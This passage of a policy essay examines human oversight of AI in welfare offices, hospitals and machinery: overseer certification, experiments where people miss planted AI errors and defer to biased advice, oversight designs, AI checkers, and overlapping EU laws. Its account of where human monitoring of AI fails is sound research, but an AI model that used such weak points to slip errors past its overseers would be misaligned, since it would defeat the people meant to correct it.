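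Canada links some competence requirements to risk. The law firm Osler lists additional training and documentation on a system's design among the requirements that can depend on its impact level. The original 2019 wording of the Canadian directive required documentation at Level II, added training courses at Level III, and required recurring courses and a way to verify that staff had completed them at Level IV. These graduated requirements are sensible, but they cover only knowledge of the system, and staff can complete a course without being able to use what it taught.

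AESIA goes further by asking for an evaluation of whether trainees have learned the material. In its example of a smart insulin pump, it recommends training patients as well as doctors and technicians, with special attention when a new version is introduced, for instance when the developer adds data on new illnesses.

### Russia's certified operator

At the Council of Europe in 2021, Russia's expert proposed including certification in the treaty. The Council's paper from Sub-Working Group 1 defines an "AI Operator" as a legal or physical person whom a national AI certification authority has certified as a system's operator.

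The certificate would have gone to the operator, the party answerable for the system, rather than to the individuals overseeing it. The operator would have been a legal person, meaning an organisation such as a company or a ministry, which can't do the overseeing itself. The welfare office could therefore have held the certificate even if none of its caseworkers had passed any test. Russia's version of the oversight clause, in the Council of Europe's other paper, makes the operator's role clearer by offering a choice between "developers and deployers" and "operators" as those who must establish human oversight.

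Russia wanted the term because the draft's alternative, "AI actors", covered everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, including the people who label its training data. Russia thought this too broad to identify who was legally responsible. A certified operator would give victims a "single entry point for litigation" and provide a link to risk assessment and oversight. The problem was real, since a claimant whose payments stop by mistake may face an office, a software company and an integrator that all blame one another. A public register showing whom to sue would help. Russia also proposed the term "Certification State" for the country whose authority had certified the operator, presumably to help when a system crosses borders.

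Other members of the group preferred a "function oriented" definition, under which whoever runs the system is its operator, with no link to certification. This protects victims better when an office has never applied for a certificate. If only certified parties count as operators, that office is not an operator, and a duty on operators would not cover the most careless users. Russia could have closed the gap by banning the use of AI systems without a certified operator, but the definition alone did not do so.

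The group reached no consensus, and the treaty governments adopted in 2024 does not define an operator. The AI Act takes the functional approach, since a welfare office becomes a deployer by using a system under its authority. Russia's single point of contact would still be worth having, and a law could create one by always allowing a victim to sue the deployer first.

### What licensing involves in air traffic control

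Air traffic control is one field that licenses individual overseers. Under Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340, trainees must score at least 75 per cent in theory examinations and pass practical assessments. They then train with live traffic under an instructor at the place where they will work.

The licence has two layers that would suit AI overseers. A *rating* shows that the controller can provide one type of service, such as controlling aircraft around an airport. A *unit endorsement* allows the controller to provide that service at a particular unit, so a controller who moves to another tower needs a new endorsement. The endorsement lasts three years at most. To renew it, a controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, taken refresher training that covers emergencies and human factors, and passed a competence assessment. Controllers also need a valid medical certificate and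 must prove their language skills. If their equipment or procedures change significantly, they need conversion training before they work in the new environment.

The rating roughly corresponds to knowledge of the field, the unit endorsement to knowledge of the system, and the emergency exercises to skill at intervening. Germany has a similar but simpler scheme for the technical supervisors of driverless vehicles, who need a technical qualification and the manufacturer's training.

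The main drawback is that a controller commonly needs two years or more to qualify fully. For much of that period the employer pays a trainee, an instructor and often a simulator team, and some trainees fail late, after most of the money has been spent. A service therefore can't replace people quickly. In the United States, where controllers also qualify facility by facility, the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2023 that 20 of 26 critical facilities were below the government's staffing threshold.

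### Whether to certify overseers

The main argument for certification is that deployers currently judge the competence of their own staff and also pay to improve it. A welfare office that is short of money therefore has a reason to find its caseworkers competent. An outside examiner has less reason to do so, and an inspector could at least check whether an overseer had ever caught an error planted as a test.

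A licence can also help an overseer resist a manager's unsafe instructions. Air traffic controllers and radiologists can lose their licences for unsafe work, so they can tell a manager that following an instruction would put their licence at risk. A caseworker without a licence cannot make this argument, though job protection would partly meet the same need.

Certification would be harder on small deployers. Suppose it takes ten working days. A national agency with 400 caseworkers can send them in groups. A town with two caseworkers would work at half strength for four weeks if it certified them in turn, and if it certified only one, nobody could oversee the software when that person was ill. The town could share certified overseers with its neighbours, though they would know less about local claimants. It might also be tempted to have the certified caseworker sign off files that only an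 uncertified colleague had read, leaving those files without competent oversight.

A short examination is also less reliable than it appears. Suppose candidates see 20 planted errors and must catch 15. Someone who catches 80 per cent of errors over the long run will fail about one time in five, while someone who catches only 65 per cent will pass about one time in four. A longer test separates them better, but one with 50 planted errors among 100 files would take each candidate nearly 17 hours at ten minutes a file.

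The most serious objection to certificates is that they can become outdated before they expire. A developer that updates the fraud software every three months will have changed it about twelve times before a three-year certificate expires. One remedy, drawn from air traffic control, is to certify stable knowledge for years and require short conversion training after each significant change. This works only if the developer tells deployers what has changed and how the new version fails.

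National certification therefore seems worth its cost only where one missed error can kill someone, there is little time to react, and examiners can agree on the right response. Grid control rooms and driverless vehicles fit that description. Radiologists already hold a professional licence, so a hospital needs to add only something like a unit endorsement for each diagnostic aid. For the welfare office, a national certificate would probably not be worth its cost. A better rule would require the office to test its caseworkers as a group on planted errors after every major update, and to show an inspector the results. Pooled results would be more reliable than a short examination of each person, although one caseworker who misses almost everything could go unnoticed.

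### When the system is better than the overseer

Oversight duties assume that a competent person can tell when the system is wrong. Suppose the diagnostic aid misjudges 50 scans in 1,000 and the radiologist, working alone, misjudges 160. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 194 scans, and the aid will be right on 152 of them. Always following her own judgement would raise the number of errors from 50 to 160, while always deferring to the aid would keep it at 50, but her review would correct none of them.

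Competence here means knowing which disagreements to act on. The radiologist might override the aid only when she can identify a reason it may be wrong, such as a patient who moved during the scan or a type of implant the developer never tested. If she corrects 20 of the aid's errors and wrongly overrides it 5 times, 35 errors remain, fewer than either makes alone. She is less accurate than the aid on average, but she knows something about these particular scans that the aid's output does not reflect.

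The caseworker may contribute knowledge and judgement that accuracy figures don't measure. Software can predict fraud better than the caseworker and still have no information about the claimant's stay in hospital last month. Even a good fraud prediction doesn't determine whether hardship justifies continuing a payment during an investigation, which is a legal judgement.

Sometimes an overseer will have no such advantage. Checking individual outputs then does more harm than good, and the deployer should give the person other tasks, such as comparing the system's results with later outcomes, watching for changes in its inputs and halting the system when something looks wrong. Article 14(4) allows this because it requires that overseers be enabled only "as appropriate and proportionate". But the deployer should have to show that the system is more accurate on the deployer's own cases, because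 a developer's average can hide a group of patients or claimants for whom the person is still more accurate.

Someone still has to be able to do the work without the system. A radiologist who reads every scan with the AI aid's marks already on it gets little practice at forming her own opinion, and the hospital may not find this out until the aid fails. Air traffic controllers have to work a minimum number of hours to keep their endorsement. A hospital could set a similar requirement by having its radiologists read one scan in ten before they see the marks. This would take extra time, but it would also show whether they can still find what the aid misses.

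## How well overseers catch errors

Every oversight duty depends on a person noticing an AI system's mistakes and correcting them. Researchers can test this by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many of the errors people find. In recent experiments, people have usually missed a large share, even when they were trained, free to disagree and confident that they had checked properly.

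To catch a wrong flag, a welfare caseworker has to notice that it deserves a closer look, judge that it is wrong, and reject it. The remedy depends on which step fails. A clearer screen may help the caseworker notice a wrong flag, but it won't help if the manager won't sign the reversal.

### Noticing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people with at least basic programming skills as each did six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, it made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail, and participants readily spotted it. In the remaining two, it made a "silent" error that passed the checks. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

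One silent error was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 silent errors and traced how far participants got with each.

| Stage | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic ones | 65 | 92% |
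| Checked something specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the error | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more errors by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39 per cent. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. In five they tested the wrong thing, in five they had the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

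In most of the failures, people were checking but did not notice the error. An inspector reading the activity logs would have found signs of oversight in 65 of the 71 cases. Asking participants how confident they were would not have revealed many of the failures either, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43.

The 39 per cent figure applies only to these errors. Detection ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks. One participant told the researchers that the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

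### Judging

A person who has seen a wrong answer may judge worse than they would have alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the full figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

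Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Both groups could read mammograms, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop. But the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and no hospital would buy a product with that error rate, so the figures don't show how often radiologists follow a real product's suggestions.

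A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested doctors who had been trained to use AI. The training programme, as registered in Akhtar (2025), *Trust or Verify?*, covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* lists 44 participants. They diagnosed six cases and could consult the AI or ignore it. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the AI's advice on three cases. That group averaged 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those was about 23 points lower.

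Automation bias also appears with ordinary equipment. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Doctors would not necessarily do better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below that of people working unaided.

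People also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, so the doctors who had it missed most of the improvement it could have given them. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a preregistered experiment that recruited 493 people, found that people also wrongly rejected an AI's judgment when it confidently accused someone. A fraud flag is an accusation too, so a caseworker might dismiss a correct flag as well as accept a false one.

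### Overseeing a biased system

The largest experiment with working professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

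About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, because participants followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

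Participants often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, yet still took on some of its bias. Even when one applicant's grade was much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system. A high override rate would have been a sign of inconsistency here, though an inspector might read it as independent judgement.

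HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants saw simulated AI recommendations and then picked three of five candidates to interview. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. A tool's influence can also wear off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits.

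Experimenters can call these choices errors only because they know the right answer or have defined bias in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an overseer in a real recruitment office may have no agreed answer to compare with. The developer may have built the system around one statistical measure of fairness, while a judge applying discrimination law has to consider the context. Nobody can show that the AI led the overseer away from the unbiased decision without first establishing what that decision was.

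### Acting under pressure

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 online workers decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, people judge only about 55 per cent correctly, and the AI advice was wrong half the time. Each worker judged eight reviews for a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer, eight with an added penalty of 80 cents per mistake, and eight where the bonus required a correct answer within 30 seconds.

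The time limit lowered accuracy by roughly 3 per cent. When the advice came with a written explanation, workers under the limit were also significantly worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Yet reviews averaged 20 seconds with the limit and 30 without it, so most workers had no need to hurry. A welfare office that sets a daily target may have the same effect on caseworkers who have ample time to meet it.

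The penalty made workers spend 40 per cent longer on their first decision but did not reliably make them more accurate. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer paid more. The difference may be due to the task. Extra effort helps only if a person can find something by looking harder, and few people can tell a fake hotel review from a real one.

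Laboratory tasks probably make correcting a recognised error look easier than it is. The programmers fixed 26 of the 30 errors they had recognised through their own tests, but they did not have to persuade a manager or justify a decision about a family. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

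### What improves detection

*Explanations* are popular but help only slightly. Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Adding an explanation to an AI's prediction improved people's accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. This means that if half of the people without explanations score above some mark, about 54 per cent of those with explanations would. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. No type of explanation did reliably better than another.

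Experiments described by Stanford HAI suggest that explanations help overseers catch errors when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. A caseworker can check a mismatch between rent and lease in seconds, but a list of twelve weighted factors is one more thing to evaluate in addition to the case.

Feedback has a much larger effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the always-right one.

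Caseworkers are mostly in the second position. They learn that a flag they accepted was wrong only if the claimant appeals, and perhaps not even then. An office could give them feedback by fully investigating a random sample of closed files every month and telling each caseworker whether their decisions were correct. The programmers fixed 28 per cent of silent errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first solutions had performed. Practice may account for some of that gain.

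Overseers are often advised to form their own judgement first, and Haduong and Smith cite a study in which people anchored less on advice when it appeared after a delay. But in their own experiment, and in that of Jones and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and many then gave up a correct answer. Jones and colleagues found that true claims persuaded better than false ones only when people were very confident at the start. Forming a judgement first therefore probably protects a radiologist with a firm opinion from bad advice more than it protects a caseworker with a vague one.

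*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a stricter routine for scientific work. The person works out the answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error and checks whether the AI finds it. This tests the system as well as the person, but it would take far too long for routine claims.

Planted errors may keep people alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent programming errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, planting one error a month would measure a caseworker's vigilance but do little to maintain it.

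More time is associated with better detection, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement it causes. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the silent errors they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, but some of that difference must be the time they spent making the fix. They also went without typing for a larger share of the successful tasks, presumably because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who monitored keystrokes could mistake careful oversight for idleness.

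The evidence on giving overseers fewer cases to review is mostly indirect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses two men who allegedly carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, past AI scanners and the staff who searched the people the scanners had flagged. The paper suggests that the staff were tired and had lost faith in scanners whose alarms were nearly always false. If so, reducing false alarms might have helped as much as hiring more searchers.

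Training in AI seems to help overseers catch errors less than knowledge of the work itself. The doctors in Pakistan had AI training and still lost accuracy. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but experience also helped the radiologists. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, citing some recent trials, that AI training may still help people use good advice. A welfare office that can afford only one should probably keep its experienced caseworkers rather than buy AI training.

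### Three designs for the person's role

Chiodo and colleagues argue that much depends on where the designer places the overseer. They use the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, a computer that can pause, query an outside source (here, the overseer) and continue with the answer. Designs differ in how many of the machine's queries have answers that could change the result.

- In *trivial monitoring* there are none. The person can let the machine finish or stop it, but can't change what it produces.
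- In a *single endpoint action* there is one, at the end. The machine does its work and the person's answer becomes the result.
- In *involved interaction* there are several, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer affects what the machine does next.

These three kinds of oversight correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction. A Turing reduction lets a machine solve more problems with the same oracle, here the human overseer, because it can consult the oracle repeatedly and build on the answers. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interaction gets the most from an overseer of given ability. Fraud software designed this way might prompt the caseworker early on to say whether a claimant does seasonal work, then use the answer to score the claim.

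An oversight design can belong to a different type in practice than it appears to. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because the lender relied on it so heavily. The lender's staff formally made the final decision, but Chiodo and colleagues class the arrangement as trivial monitoring because software could have done what the staff did.

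They want the law to require at least an endpoint action in high-stakes uses, and preferably involved interaction. They regard the trade-off between a person's influence and clear responsibility as unavoidable. After forty exchanges between a caseworker and a system, for example, it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused a wrong suspension.

The argument shows what a person could influence, not what they will notice. The programmers could question the agent, edit its code and run their own tests as often as they liked, yet they left 61 per cent of the silent errors in place. Calling the power to stop "trivial" also understates its value. When software is suspending payments across a whole district, being able to stop it may protect more families than discussing each claim at length.

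### Whether more people means less harm

In 2022 the public-policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people could not do what the policies expected of them, and that the policies made flawed algorithms look legitimate and shielded agencies and vendors from blame. Green wanted agencies to show that the planned oversight works before using an algorithm. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called the overseer a "moral crumple zone" because the overseer absorbs the blame while the system stays in use, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

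Later experiments, which included hundreds of professionals as well as online volunteers, support Green's first point for overseers who work without feedback. They also suggest that "could not" is too strong, since the programmers nearly doubled their success in one session and people who learned the right answers soon stopped trusting a bad assistant.

Adding reviewers is a poor substitute for such changes. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists read 19.8 per cent of cases correctly, and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. If one correct reading were enough to prevent a mistake and readers' mistakes were independent, two inexperienced readers would catch about 36 per cent of the errors and three about 48 per cent, so it would take three to match one very experienced reader. These estimates are optimistic, because the same wrong suggestion would mislead all three.

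The extra reviewers would still be named in the log, so they could be blamed for errors they missed. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the human driver to do. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, misclassified her for about four seconds, and alerted the driver with 0.2 seconds left, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. Investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, but liability fell on the driver, not the company.

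For such cases Chiodo and colleagues suggest looking at British asbestos law. When a worker had been exposed by several employers and nobody could tell whose fibres caused the cancer, the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the risk it had created. A court could divide the cost of wrong suspensions between the software house and the welfare office in the same way, without first establishing which of them caused each one. Both would then have less to gain from having a caseworker to blame.

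Adding overseers in riskier settings can reduce harm, provided they know something the system doesn't, judge cases independently, and find out when they were wrong. If an office can't meet these conditions, adding overseers mainly increases the number of people it can hold responsible.

### What these experiments may miss

Defenders of oversight can reply that overseers need not catch every error. Suppose a fault produces ten wrong flags and a caseworker has a 40 per cent chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, caseworkers will catch at least one flag more than 99 per cent of the time. One catch exposes the fault if the caseworker reports it and the team leader investigates, and a developer who expects that has a reason to test more carefully. This is the best argument for keeping mediocre overseers. It is weaker when the screen hides the fault from everyone in the same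 way, and there is little direct evidence that developers are deterred.

Oversight also gives the person affected someone to talk to. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. A caseworker can explain a suspension, listen to what the claimant says about a hospital stay and correct the decision a week later. This helps the claimant even if the caseworker missed the error at first. However, a sympathetic explanation of a wrong decision may persuade the claimant not to appeal.

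Another reply is that laboratory tasks understate how well experienced staff catch errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which a chatbot prepared material for specialists before the consultation. The researchers couldn't reliably tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had no such help, which suggests that the specialists hadn't just copied the AI. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial can't show how the specialists would have handled a wrong suggestion.

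The radiologists' results show that experience helps, and real overseers know their cases better than volunteers do, but they also see far fewer errors. Experimenters often make a third or half of the advice wrong, whereas a good system may be right hundreds of times in a row. Zhang's thesis, based partly on experiments with lay users, found that people relied too much on AI in hard decisions and after repeated use. Experiments may therefore make experienced staff look more vigilant than they are at work, because frequent errors remind them that the system can fail.

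### AI that helps people oversee

A second AI system can relieve overseers by looking for errors and directing people to the likely ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

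Litvak did not count false alarms, which determine how much work is left for people. *To Err Is Human* (2025) counted them for a tool that checks AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the tool reported, or 83 per cent. In a separate test, the tool found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes.

If a checker performed like that on the welfare office's 10,000 monthly decisions, 500 of them wrong, it would send caseworkers about 360 files, 300 of which contained errors. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 60 hours. In practice the office should expect many more false alarms, because 95 per cent of its decisions are correct, whereas the papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each. The other 200 wrong decisions would still go through unless someone sampled the files the checker had passed.

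People also tend to believe a checker. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. A caseworker who sees that a second system has cleared a file may stop reading it. The office should therefore test both its staff and the checker with planted errors, including omissions such as a missing hospital letter.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments at an X-ray facility in which a human worked with a team of AI agents. The human caught the errors behind 18, 8 and 18 per cent of all corrections, and the agents caught most of the rest, including many of their own. The human rarely fixed anything but noticed some patterns that the agents had missed. In one case, the human noticed that measurements kept landing on a grid of 0.05 millimetres although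 the team had allowed steps of 0.01, and an agent then corrected the code.

### Agents that act faster than people can read

Suppose an AI agent at a welfare office makes 20 changes to payment records a minute, and a caseworker needs 30 seconds to read each one. The caseworker can read only two a minute, so the backlog grows by 18 every minute. Nine more caseworkers would be enough to keep up, but they would be doing the rapid, repetitive approval that people do worst.

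Sorting the agent's actions by whether they are reversible is more realistic. The agent can correct a misspelt address immediately, and a caseworker can check a sample of these corrections the next day. The agent should hold a suspension until a caseworker has reviewed it. This delays a small part of the agent's work and gives the caseworker time to read that part properly.

Some actions have to happen faster than a person can react. The Uber driver had a fifth of a second to understand a warning and respond to it, which is too little time for even an attentive, well-trained driver. In such settings, people have to reduce the risk beforehand by testing the system, limiting where it runs and making sure it brakes without them. A person at the wheel may still help with slower problems, as long as neither the company nor a court relies on that person to prevent the fast ones.

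## When several oversight laws apply to one system

A caseworker who checks a fraud flag may be carrying out duties under more than one law. The AI Act will require the welfare office to assign someone to oversee the software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may entitle the claimant to have a person reconsider the decision, and national benefits law may restrict who can suspend a payment.

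Lawmakers can't easily merge separate laws that have their own authorities and starting dates, so they write clauses that govern how one law applies alongside another. By contrast, when two oversight clauses in a 2021 treaty draft repeated each other, the drafters could merge them.

### Five ways to connect two laws

*Both duties can apply in full.* Lawmakers usually signal this with the words "without prejudice to". Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces a duty to assign overseers that is "without prejudice to other deployer obligations under Union or national law". An office that has assigned a trained caseworker therefore still owes the claimant whatever the GDPR requires. This is the safest technique for the claimant because both duties remain, but the office must work out for itself whether one caseworker can fulfil them.

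*The more specific law can prevail.* Courts often apply this principle when two rules of equal rank conflict, and lawmakers can also write it into a statute. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a right to a review of decisions about them, but it excludes "business users" as defined in a 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat businesses. Business users are, roughly, professionals who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform. They have that regulation's complaint procedure instead, which does not expressly guarantee a human reviewer. Which procedure applies to a self-employed courier therefore depends on whether the courier is a business user, and the courier and the platform may disagree about that.

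*Meeting one duty can count as meeting another.* Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them in use. For financial institutions, this duty is "deemed to be fulfilled" if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law, according to the European Commission's page on Article 26. A bank with credit-scoring software thus needs no second monitoring system, which avoids some pointless work because banks already have risk committees and supervisors who inspect them. But governance rules are mainly about whether a bank controls its own risks, and a bank can do that well while wrongly refusing loans to single parents.

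The exemption covers monitoring but not the separate duty to assign competent overseers. It is also unclear which institutions qualify. In comments to the Council of the EU in early 2026, Ireland asked for a definition of "financial institution" in the AI Act, but lawmakers did not add one.

The AI Act uses a stricter version of the same technique for cybersecurity. A system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This substitution is easier to defend because both laws address cybersecurity.

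*One procedure can serve several laws.* A smart insulin pump can fall under both medical-device law and the AI Act. Its manufacturer may combine the tests and documents that the two laws require, and an outside body that already assesses medical devices can, under certain conditions, examine the AI as well. The European Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine these procedures. Combining them reduces paperwork, but the oversight duty still applies, so the patient must still be able to override the pump.

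The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which of the AI Act's requirements for such products can be limited because product law protects people at least as well. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that members of the European Parliament argued during the negotiations that the Act's obligations could be less stringent for products such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys.

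The Commission may limit Article 14, which covers designing for oversight, but not Article 26, which covers staffing it. A hospital could therefore still have to assign a competent overseer even if the manufacturer's duty to build a usable override was reduced. The Commission may not lower the overall level of protection, so before limiting the manufacturer's duty it would have to find a rule in medical-device law that protects patients as well as the override does, and a rule requiring a legible display would not be enough.

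*Lawmakers can move the duty to another law.* They did this with machinery in 2026. It is the riskiest of the five techniques because the old duty can end before the new one exists.

### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct regime

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by Section B laws, and the product law has to supply the rest. On 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

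The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules that lawmakers have empowered it to make. These acts must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

The case for the change is that two laws can cover the same hazard. A forklift manufacturer already assesses the safety of its brakes under machinery law. If the brakes use AI, a second law also applies, possibly with different documents and a different authority. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a note from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, reports that lawmakers wanted to prevent overlaps and inconsistent interpretations. Machinery law also covers oversight. From January 2027 it will require, where relevant,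 that a person supervising an autonomous mobile machine can stop it remotely or move it to a safe position.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) presents the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. It describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. The system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. There is no warning, and no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

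Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that nobody yet knows how fully machinery law will reproduce its safeguards. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. But Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard only explains how to meet a legal requirement and can't replace a missing requirement.

Their worry about a two-year limbo is less justified than it looks, because the AI Act's own requirements for regulated products also start on 2 August 2028. Forklifts would not have been covered any earlier if machinery had stayed in Section A under the new timetable. The danger is that the delegated acts arrive late or leave something out. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to such an act and can extend that period by two more. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would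 have to adopt an act by about the start of April 2028, which would leave manufacturers very little time to redesign a brake.

A larger problem is that Article 26 is missing from the list of rules the Commission must carry over and does not apply directly to products in Section B. Machinery law could therefore require the manufacturer to make the forklift's AI easy to oversee without requiring the warehouse to assign anyone competent to oversee it. EU workplace-safety law fills part of the gap by requiring employers to train people to use work equipment, but it was not written with automation bias in mind.

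Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for changing too little. In her view, the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly buy time. For machinery, she and the unions can't both be fully right. If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements closely, manufacturers will do much the same work under another law; otherwise, workers may lose some protection.

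Lawmakers could have avoided this gap by keeping machinery in Section A until the delegated acts applied. A delay in those acts would then have prolonged the duplication, but an AI-specific oversight duty would still have covered forklifts.

### The right to human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

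The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company can add an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA explained in outline how it calculated scores but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

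The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender makes the final decision but can't explain the score, while the agency can explain it but would have no duties under Article 22. The ruling does not specify how much reliance counts as strong. A lender that rejects nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on it strongly, but the answer is less clear for a lender that rejects half of them.

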